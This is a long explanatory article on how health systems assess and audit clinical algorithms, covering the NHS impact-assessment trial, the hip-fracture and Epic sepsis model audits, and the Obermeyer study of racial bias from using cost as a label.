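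After the workshop, the developers would revise their template and propose remedies. The panellists would have two to four weeks to comment, and could tell the committee whether they thought the project should go ahead. Their view would be only advisory, and the institute acknowledged that the discussion might not change the product. The institute wrote that patients would ideally meet again before the product went into use, and once more afterwards.

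The workshops would make the process more expensive than a privacy assessment. The institute suggested paying panellists £20 to £30 an hour. For 30 panellists and five projects, it estimated £13,800 to £20,700 in pay, plus £5,000 to £7,000 for recruitment and administration. This comes to about £3,800 to £5,500 per project, not counting staff or venues. The pay estimate assumes all 30 people attend all five workshops, so the cost would be lower with 8 to 12 people at each. A developer's team would need roughly 9 to 11 hours for its first draft, the workshop and the revisions.

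### How the committee would decide

The committee would have at least 11 members: an independent chair, a deputy chair from a patients' rights or civil society organisation, two social scientists, a biomedical scientist, a computer scientist, an expert in law and data ethics, two patient representatives and two members of the AI Lab. The developers would present their case, and the committee would decide by majority vote.

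Some of the questions the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote for the committee are about the process: did the team revise its template after the workshop, and did the rapporteur record any concerns that are missing from the developer's version? If the two accounts differed significantly, the committee could send the assessment back or refuse access. Other questions are about the project itself, including whether committee members agree with the best and worst cases, whether the remedies are satisfactory, and whether a patient would find them reasonable.

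The answers to these questions show whether a team took the exercise seriously better than they show whether its predictions are right. The institute did not set a numerical standard, such as the share of cancers that the lung software may miss. It expected the committee's decisions to set precedents over time, so the first applicants would know the least about what was acceptable.

Developers told the institute they worried about revealing commercially sensitive information. Some interviewees also thought that publication might encourage teams to write for public relations. The institute kept detailed technical information out of the template and, in its user guide, required publication only for successful applications. The committee would announce its decisions within a month, so outsiders might learn that it had refused a project without being able to read the assessment. Refused applications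 would be some of the best evidence of whether the committee was willing to use its power.

### Problems the designers left open

The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged weaknesses in its proposal. Data access committees have mostly dealt with privacy, so their members may not know how to judge a tool's effects on inequality or on the work of nurses. With only two representatives among the committee's 11 members, patients could have little influence. Because the committee would be part of the NHS, it might face pressure to approve projects the NHS wanted. No law required the committee to exist, so it would depend on continued NHS funding.

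Other organisations would have trouble copying the design. The AI Lab would organise the workshops for the imaging platform, but it was unclear who would pay participants elsewhere. There was also no established group of professionals to carry out the assessments, whereas organisations can hire consultants for environmental assessments. Without a central body, companies might have to assess themselves in the short term, which the institute considered a poor substitute for independent scrutiny.

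The institute also described how an assessment could fail even if everyone followed the steps. A team could carefully list the likely harms and then go ahead anyway, or it could use a poor assessment to justify a project. There was no agreed way to tell a good AIA from a bad one. The institute therefore wanted a trial to test whether the process made developers consider more impacts, involved the people affected, and reduced harm.

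### What happened to the trial

The NHS planned to start trialling the assessment in spring 2022. NHS England's web page *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, describes it as "being trialled" for access to national imaging collections such as the COVID-19 chest database. A notice on the page describes the wider AI programme as completed. The page links to the institute's report, user guide and template, but not to any results. It does link to the final report of a related public dialogue about how the NHS should grant access to health data.

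No completed assessment from the trial has come to light, nor has any evaluation of the trial, so there is no public evidence that the design works. It is also unclear whether any developer took part in a workshop, whether the committee refused anyone access because of an assessment, or whether any team changed its product.

It is also unclear whether the imaging platform ever opened to developers, as no record of this has been found. The AI Lab did pilot a store of approved imaging tools, similar to the planned app store. According to NHS England's *AI Deployment Platform*, it was first tested with radiology networks in the East Midlands and the Thames Valley. The store helped hospitals choose finished products but did not give developers access to scans, so it could not replace the check on data access that the institute had designed.

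The AI Lab has closed. It began in 2019 with £250 million, according to Digital Health's *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025). The health department later cut its investment by £111 million, Digital Health reported in *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m*. Cresswell and Williams (2026), in *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, give the Lab's dates as 2019 to 2024 and its funding as £143.5 million.

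Cresswell and Williams compared the Lab with two earlier NHS technology programmes. From 85 interviews and more than 1,000 documents about the Lab, they found that it lacked central coordination and that the pandemic had made its problems worse. Most evaluation happened after the work was done, too late to correct much. They also found that the NHS repeatedly failed to apply lessons from one programme to the next. These problems may help explain why the AIA trial left so little trace, but they are not direct evidence of what went wrong. Even an unsuccessful trial could have taught other health systems something if the NHS had published, for example, how many developers applied and how long the workshops delayed them.

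### What the NHS uses now

The NHS has several other ways of checking AI, most of which apply after a project has requested data. NHS England's *AI knowledge repository A - Z of resources* includes a 2020 buyer's guide, with questions to consider before buying a product, and a framework for introducing and monitoring AI in London's health and care system. NHS England's data science team has written a template for model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model, and coordinated a public transparency record for software that moderates ratings and reviews.

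The NHS and the health department have helped to run the AI Airlock, Britain's first regulatory "sandbox" for medical devices that use AI. A sandbox lets regulators and developers study real products together to find out where the rules need to change. The pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*.

These measures add to the rules that already existed when the Ada Lovelace Institute designed its assessment. In 2022, the law required developers to meet medical device and data protection rules, while the NHS code of conduct for digital health products and the national evidence standards for them were voluntary. The institute found gaps in public participation, published documentation and the assessment of effects on society. A buyer's guide or a model card can help a hospital ask better questions, but neither requires a developer to meet a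 panel of patients before building a product.

### How far control over data can reach

Controlling access to data gives a health service power over private companies without a new law. The health service can also use this power early, when a developer can still change the design easily. For example, at an early workshop, the developer of the Thai eye-screening tool might have learned that some patients would struggle to reach a hospital.

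Acting early also means judging a product that may not exist yet. The committee would know what a company intended to build, but not how accurate the result would be or which hospitals would use it. Some effects appear only once staff start using a tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2020 study of Sepsis Watch, an early-warning system. Its developers introduced it in close consultation with nurses and other hospital staff, but clinicians still unexpectedly had to act as go-betweens for the system and their colleagues. A panel reviewing a request for training data could hardly have predicted this.

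The committee's power would also shrink over time. It could require an updated assessment as a condition of continued access, but the institute acknowledged that the committee could not add a check just before a product went into use. Withdrawing access would stop a company from using the images further, but would not by itself remove finished products from hospitals. The institute left monitoring after launch to the existing system for reporting problems with medical devices.

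Most importantly, developers who use other data would never go before the committee. A company could train its lung software on scans from private clinics or from another country and still sell it to the NHS. A sepsis alert built from American hospital records would not need the images. If the process were slow or demanding, some developers might choose other data to avoid it.

This approach therefore works best for a health service with a large collection of data that developers cannot easily replace. A single hospital with a few thousand scans has much less to bargain with, but companies also want its contracts. If the hospital required an assessment before signing one, it could examine a finished product, whatever data the developer had used to train it.

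## How an audit of a clinical algorithm is carried out

Once a product exists, a hospital can test it instead of relying on forecasts of its effects. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) divide an audit into five stages in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The team, most of whom worked at Google, designed the method for companies to examine their own products before launch.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main records |
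|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, whom it could affect and what standard it must meet | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interview the people who built it and list the ways it could fail | List of people involved, first analysis of risks |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents and data needed for the tests | Checklist, model card, description of the training data |
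| Testing | Look for failures, starting with the most serious risks | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the standard and recommend action | Repair plan, development history, summary report |

An artifact here is any record of the product's development. If records are missing, the auditors may be able to make the engineers write them. Raji and colleagues call the whole process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and think it should sometimes end with the company abandoning the product.

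Because there is no universal standard, Raji and colleagues suggest testing a product against the company's own principles, such as fairness or privacy. But a principle like fairness doesn't specify how large a difference in error rates between two groups is acceptable, and they leave that question open. They also acknowledge that an internal audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation.

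Liu and colleagues adapted the five stages for medicine and separated the developer's tasks from the hospital's. Their main example is a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports the audit of this model. It was a first-party audit because the team had built the model themselves, training it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia.

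### Deciding what could go wrong

The auditors first write down the tool's intended use and intended impact. The hip model's intended use was to find fractures in emergency patients, who would be admitted under the orthopaedic team and have more scans if necessary. Its intended impact included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Two hospitals might buy the same tool for different reasons and so need to measure different things. Liu and colleagues also want auditors to name any outcome so serious that it should never happen, comparable to a surgeon operating on the wrong limb.

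In the mapping stage, the auditors use an engineering technique called failure modes and effects analysis. A failure mode is a pattern of errors that recurs under certain conditions. The auditors follow an X-ray from the machine to the ward, asking at each point what could go wrong, what would happen to the patient, and whether anyone would notice.

Auditors then score each possible failure for severity, frequency and how easily staff could detect it, and combine the scores into a "risk priority number". In the hip audit, the scales ran from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill someone, and a frequency of 4 meant it could happen several times a day. The auditors left out detection because staff could not easily have noticed most of the errors, so nearly every failure would have received the same detection score. Auditors use the numbers only to decide what to test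 first, and Liu and colleagues warn against using them to set a cut-off for acceptable risk.

The auditors next collect the model's outputs, suitable test data, earlier evaluations and technical documents. Liu and colleagues give low priority to obtaining the full training data, because a model can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still fail elsewhere. A good description of the training data is often more useful, since it can show which patients were poorly represented.

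### Testing the hip-fracture model

The hip model did very well in a conventional test. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested it on 400 X-rays from the Adelaide hospital, half of which showed fractures. The model's area under the curve (AUC), or the chance that it scored a fractured hip above an unfractured one, was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. At the chosen threshold, it caught 95.5% of the fractures and raised one false alarm.

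A radiologist then examined the model's ten errors to see what they had in common, a method called exploratory error analysis. Patients with abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease, were unusually common among the errors. The team searched the 400 images for more such patients and found six in total. The model made errors on half of these six, compared with 2.5% of all the images. It also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would probably have found obvious.

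Six patients are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept this, but argue that this kind of search is meant to discover possible dangers. A larger study would have to confirm them.

In subgroup testing, auditors compare an algorithm's results across groups of patients, most of which they choose in advance. They can define some groups using data already in the records, such as age and sex. Other groups depend on clinical knowledge, and a specialist may have to label the images by hand. The team found no obvious weakness in the hip model for the groups it had chosen, which included patients with different types of fracture. It could not compare racial or ethnic groups because it had no data on patients' race or ethnicity.

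Liu and colleagues' example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs shows why clinical knowledge matters in an audit. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. Doctors use chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients who were already being treated. It did worse on patients without a drain, for whom a warning would have been most useful.

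Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a tool fail. Researchers who tested a COVID-19 model this way found that the position of a patient's shoulders, or the markers that show left and right on a chest X-ray, could mislead it. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes related tests for models that use patient records. Testers enter the same medical facts in a different form, or move the decision threshold, and count how many decisions change. With data from 130 American hospitals, changing the form of the entries made almost no difference, but moving the threshold changed as many as 49% of decisions.

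The most serious problem with the hip model appeared when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested it on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's medical centre in California. The AUC was still 0.980, so the model still ranked fractures above unfractured hips. But it caught only 75% of fractures, because the rest scored below the threshold chosen in Adelaide. The team considered the model unusable at Stanford with that threshold.

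Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised the share of fractures caught to 97.4%, but the model then falsely flagged about 12% of unfractured hips. The team chose the new threshold using the same 81 images, so a hospital would need to check it on other patients before relying on it.

### Acting on the results

After the tests, the auditors recommend whether to keep using the tool and what to change. The developer can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it got wrong, adjust the threshold, or narrow the intended use. Substantial changes may have to go back to the regulator. The hospital can have a clinician check the results, stop using the tool for some patients, or withdraw it entirely.

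For the hip model, Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring patients with deformed thigh bones and excluding them if the weakness proves real. Exclusion would work only if staff could identify these patients before the model analysed their X-rays. It could also create a two-tier service, in which excluded patients miss out on any benefit from the tool.

A hospital can also set a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which staff must switch the tool off immediately. Agreeing on this level is easier before a failure than after one, when some doctors may already depend on the tool. The hospital needs a plan for working without the tool, because withdrawing it suddenly can harm patients too.

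The final report records the tests, the risks and the decisions, and the auditors plan when to repeat the audit. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report errors to regulators even when staff caught them in time, since another hospital may lack the same safeguards. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues planned a randomised trial as their next step.

### Who audits, and what they can see

First-, second- and third-party audits differ in who controls publication as well as in independence and access:

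| | First-party audit | Second-party audit | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A developer tests its own model | A hospital tests a model it bought | Outside researchers test a model on sale |
| Independence | Weakest, because the auditors work for the organisation responsible | Greater, although the hospital may not want to admit to a bad purchase | Potentially strongest, but weaker if the developer pays |
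| Usual access | Potentially everything | The tool's scores, the hospital's own patient data and its staff | Often only the outputs, unless the developer or a hospital helps |
| Who decides whether to publish | The organisation responsible | The hospital, within the limits of its contract | The auditors, unless they accepted conditions in return for access |

Auditors who have access only to an algorithm's outputs can submit cases and see the results. They can measure accuracy if they know the correct answers, and they can alter the cases to see what changes the score. Liu and colleagues call this a "black box" audit and think it offers most of the benefits of seeing the code.

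With patient-level data, auditors can compare the tool's scores with what happened to each patient. They can also check whether the tool works equally well for different groups, whether a warning came before doctors had acted, and how many alarms each ward would receive.

Access to the model itself makes it easier to find which inputs cause errors and to design difficult tests. Developers rarely allow such "white box" audits because they want to protect their intellectual property. Even complete access to the code would not show whether nurses act on the model's alerts.

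Auditors need documents and conversations with staff. Documents can show which outcome the developer trained the model to predict and which version was running when an error occurred. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, propose that clinical tools automatically log their data sources, model version and individual decisions, so that an auditor could trace an unfair result to its origin. They demonstrated the idea on 1,000 artificial patient records with a planted gender bias, but real auditors would not know beforehand what kind of bias to look for.

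### The test of Epic's first sepsis model

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan, when hundreds of American hospitals were already using it. The university's hospital was an Epic customer, so this was a second-party audit, but the researchers were independent of Epic and published their results. They used the model's scores and medical records from 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019.

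The researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. They found an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

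Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, or about 70 in every 1,000. For every 1,000 stays, the model flagged 180, including only about 23 of the 70 with sepsis, so roughly seven out of eight alerts were false alarms.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the adjustments a hospital would make before using the model. The company said the low threshold would suit a rapid response team checking many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

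Epic was right that a hospital should choose a threshold to suit the people who receive the alerts. But a higher threshold could not have reduced the number of missed cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients might have benefited from the alerts, but they made up only about 7% of the sepsis cases.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to define it, which one of the researchers called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. He also said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

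The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect a decision the alert was supposed to prompt.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it using their own patients' records. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues ran the old version in the background for comparison. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site and threshold.

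Wong and colleagues also tested the new version against the time when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which are signs that they suspected sepsis. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. When the model correctly identified a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site. The 2021 results therefore don't describe Epic's current model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

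Later summaries can hide this difference. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported on a 2026 review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic pointed out that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. That is a fair reason not to judge the current version by the average, but it doesn't weaken the review's advice that hospitals test these tools locally.

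In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing the scores to clinicians. They compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 for the definition used in hospital quality reporting, 0.89 for the one most common in clinical research, and 0.85 for one designed for public health surveillance.

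The choice of patients affected the results even more. With the research definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 for all patients to 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits in the study ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Giving them low scores raises a model's overall AUC but does little to help doctors decide which sicker patients need treatment. A hospital comparing two audits should therefore check that both used similar patients and the same definition of sepsis.

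### Why one audit is not enough

A software update can make an audit out of date. Even without an update, a model's accuracy can change when a hospital starts treating different patients. The first Epic sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A hospital that opens a large cancer unit therefore cannot assume that its old audit results still apply.

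Adjusting a model to local patients can improve its performance. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth that had previously performed well. When researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, its AUC was only 0.60, but this rose to 0.75 after they refitted the model to the local data. The refitted model needs its own audit because the earlier results are for a different version.

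Clinicians also change their behaviour in response to a tool. If nurses treat infections early because of an alert, some patients will never develop sepsis, and those successful alerts may look like false alarms in the records. Auditors therefore need to examine what staff did after each alert as well as whether the patient developed sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's accuracy every week for five and a half months and found no decline. This is encouraging, but clinicians could not see the scores, so the study could not show how their reactions would affect the results. In everyday use, hospitals may not have a reliable record of which patients had the condition. Liu and colleagues suggest using incident reports and staff feedback in such cases, but make clear that this evidence is limited.

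Monitoring achieves little unless someone has the authority to act on it. In *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026) propose agreeing in advance who must respond to each kind of warning, and when a hospital should recalibrate or suspend a tool. They did not test this plan in a hospital. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that plans for detecting a decline in accuracy were generally weak. Seven of the 20 studies whose evaluations it examined had relied only on past data.

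### Auditing tools that write notes

Generative AI tools produce text instead of a score. A note-writing assistant, for example, can draft the doctor's record of an appointment from its audio. Researchers are also studying generative tools that suggest diagnoses and write messages to patients, but the same 2026 review found that few had tested them prospectively in emergency departments. The methods for auditing these tools are therefore less settled, although the five stages can still guide an audit.

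A note is hard to audit mainly because it has no single correct version. Two accurate notes on the same appointment can use different words and include different details, so the auditors cannot grade a draft by comparing it with a single reference note. They need a recording or transcript, and clinicians who can judge whether the draft omits, misstates or invents anything important. A missing allergy matters far more than a clumsy sentence, so the auditors should count the errors and rate the severity of each. They can also measure performance on specific tasks, for example by calculating the share of medicines mentioned in the conversation that the draft records correctly.

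A generative tool may write a different note each time it processes the same recording, so auditors should run each test several times. Useful subgroups to compare include patients with different accents, those who speak through an interpreter, and those with speech difficulties. For adversarial tests, an actor could correct a date halfway through a sentence, or describe a relative's illness to see whether the tool records it as the patient's own.

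Doctors are supposed to check the draft, so the auditors should examine the signed note too. If doctors correct nearly every serious error, the auditors still need to measure how much time that takes. An audit of the drafts alone will underestimate the danger if doctors start approving them without reading them carefully. The auditors could test for this in a simulation by adding errors to some drafts and counting how many the doctors catch.

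Hospitals also need a way to repeat the tests when a supplier changes the underlying language model. They could keep a fixed set of recordings for this and add new ones so that the supplier cannot tune the tool to the test. A log of each draft, the model version and the doctor's changes, similar to the one Alu and colleagues propose, would help auditors find when a problem began. It could also help them trace errors that spread to other clinical algorithms, which can use written notes as input. For example, an invented symptom in a note could affect a patient's risk score long after the appointment.

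## How an audit detects unequal treatment: the algorithm that used cost as a measure of need

To check whether a tool serves two groups of patients equally, an auditor has to decide which numbers to compare and what counts as a correct prediction. The first choice matters because the same tool can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. The best-known audit of a health algorithm depended on the second choice. It found serious racial bias in a tool that predicted its label, the cost of care, about equally well for Black and white patients.

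### Four ways to compare groups

Suppose a tool gives each patient a score and selects those with the highest scores for extra help. Later records show which patients had high needs. The auditor can then calculate four measures for each group:

| Measure | Formula, within each group |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | Patients selected ÷ all patients |
| Sensitivity | High-need patients selected ÷ all high-need patients |
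| False positive rate | Other patients selected ÷ all other patients |
| Calibration | Among patients with a predicted risk of *r*, the share with high needs should be *r* |

If a tool is calibrated within both groups, patients with the same score are equally likely to have high needs, whichever group they belong to. A weaker test requires only that patients with the same score have the same average need in both groups.

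These measures can conflict when need is more common in one group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in group A have high needs, but only 100 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It selects 160 high-need patients and 80 others from group A, and 80 high-need patients and 90 others from group B. The share of selected patients who have high needs is

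(*s* × *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false positive rate and *p* is the share of the group with high needs. This comes to 67% in group A and 47% in group B, so being selected means something different in each group. A higher threshold for group B would bring the two figures closer together, but the tool would then miss more of that group's high-need patients. A tool that made no errors would avoid this conflict, but it would still select 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

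### A perfect prediction of the wrong outcome

Unequal treatment can also arise when both groups have the same needs. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have high needs. An algorithm predicts every patient's cost of care perfectly, and a programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is above a threshold. It admits 160 of the high-need patients in group A but only 100 in group B, because patients in group B receive less care for the same illnesses. Nobody else is above the threshold.

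| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-cost patients admitted | 160 of 160 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| High-need patients admitted | 160 of 200 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| High-need patients left out | 40 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 16% | 10% |

An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would find no errors. Examining only the admitted patients wouldn't reveal a problem either, since all of them have high needs. The selection rates differ, but the auditor can't tell from them alone whether group B is healthier or gets less care. To find the problem, the auditor has to measure need separately from cost and look at the patients the programme left out.

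### What the 2019 audit found

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in commercial software that hospitals and insurers used across the United States. The software helped them choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

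The researchers worked with a large academic hospital to study its primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 who were covered by contracts that made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, classified by the race they had reported to the hospital. All were insured, 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

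Few auditors get as much access as this team had. The researchers could see the algorithm's scores, the kinds of insurance data it used and the label it predicted, and could link the scores to patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They obtained all this without the manufacturer's help and contacted the company only after finishing their analysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They focused on calibration, checking whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

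A count of illnesses depends partly on who has seen a doctor, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension (their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher), diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. These results make it unlikely that the gap came only from how the hospital recorded diagnoses.

When the researchers compared the scores with costs, the disparity almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it predicted spending, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Spending on them was lower for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons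 including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors, but they could not tell from their data how much each contributed.

### What the 46.5% figure means

For the study's most quoted result, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

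Black patients made up 17.7% of the group the algorithm automatically selected and 46.5% of the group selected in the simulation, compared with about 12% of the records in the sample. These percentages are not the shares of Black patients who received help or would have received it. The simulation measures the size of the disparity well, but it does not forecast what a corrected algorithm would achieve, because it used illnesses recorded in the year after the prediction, data that would not have been available when the prediction was made.

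Doctors made the final decisions for many patients and could have corrected the scores, but they did little to change the result. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random from those with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard if reviewers start from a biased list and are not told what it measures.

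### Training the algorithm on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race as an input, and the researchers tested all three on patients they had held back from training.

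| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The resulting share is a more realistic estimate of what a new label could achieve than the 46.5% in the simulation. The new model was better at identifying sick patients, although it identified fewer of the expensive ones.

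The best label depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since one aim was to save money, and they note that the rest of the industry did the same. But they cite evidence that care management works mainly by preventing health crises and raises some other costs, such as primary care. Even the number of illnesses is an imperfect label, because the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones who would benefit most from extra help.

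After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, which is strong evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. That reduction was measured on stored data and does not show that any patient received different care.

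### The response from regulators and the company

The published study did not name the algorithm or its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. News reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. On October 25, 2019, New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it (Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*). Their letter called the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not the company had intended them (Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*).

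UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The researchers had also found that it predicted cost well, but hospitals were using the predictions to decide who needed help. The company also said that Impact Pro used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care, which doctors could then address. This information might help patients whose doctors act on it, but it would not change the ranking that determined who entered the programme automatically.

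It is harder to establish whether the audit changed the product. In 2019 the researchers said they were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to include the improvements in a later version. *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay*, an account from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, mentions the New York investigation but neither its outcome nor a corrected version of Impact Pro. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) includes the study in a review of 35 attempts to reduce bias, published up to November 2022. Most reported success, but none had been evaluated in real clinical settings.

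### Testing other algorithms for the same problem

The study did lead to a method that other organisations can use. In November 2019, Chicago Booth started an initiative to help health organisations check their algorithms. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, set out its advice in four stages: list every algorithm in use, screen each one for bias, retrain or suspend the biased ones, and assign people to prevent new problems. The main part of the screening is a test of the label:

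1. Identify the decision the algorithm informs, and write down what it should ideally predict.
2. Find out what it actually predicts. Staff may know only that it measures "risk", so this can mean searching the developer's documents.
3. Sort patients into bands by score.
4. For each band, calculate the average of the ideal outcome separately for each group.
5. If patients with the same score have different needs, look for a better label and repeat the test.

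The first step cannot be automated, because someone has to decide what the algorithm is for. The playbook gives other examples of labels that may mislead. An emergency department's triage score may depend partly on the resources a patient is expected to use, which vary with race and insurance. A model that predicts missed appointments may treat someone who could not get transport like someone who chose not to come.

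The test is reliable only if the auditor measures need accurately. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) describes a similar test of X-ray models that uses measures such as length of hospital stay. That test assumes that equally healthy patients in different groups have the same pattern of stays. If one group goes home earlier because of poor insurance, the test will be biased. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures, as they did when they compared illnesses with laboratory results.

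Later work found similar problems. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found that care management models trained on a nationally representative survey also inherited racial bias. A STAT investigation reported problems with several algorithms in hospitals across the country, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Healthcare software algorithms inadvertently infuse racism into care* (2020). Doctors' diagnoses can also be a biased measure of illness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Its scores understate the true risk of diabetes for every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have been diagnosed.

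In 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its own Medicare risk models for racial bias, using the definition from the 2019 study, and reported finding none. This was a first-party audit, and Milliman had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the finding is plausible because the models relied on diagnoses and covered only people with Medicare, whose access to care may vary less than that of the whole population. A hospital's risk score may therefore not have the same flaw as Impact Pro.

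### When a better label is not available

A hospital that buys an algorithm often cannot change its label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found that removing some of the inputs can help. They used an artificial version of the 2019 data that the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. One model predicted future costs from 150 inputs, including past costs, race, sex and age, while a simpler model used only 128 inputs about current health. At every programme size they tested, the simpler model selected more Black patients and more patients who would later have at least three chronic diseases.

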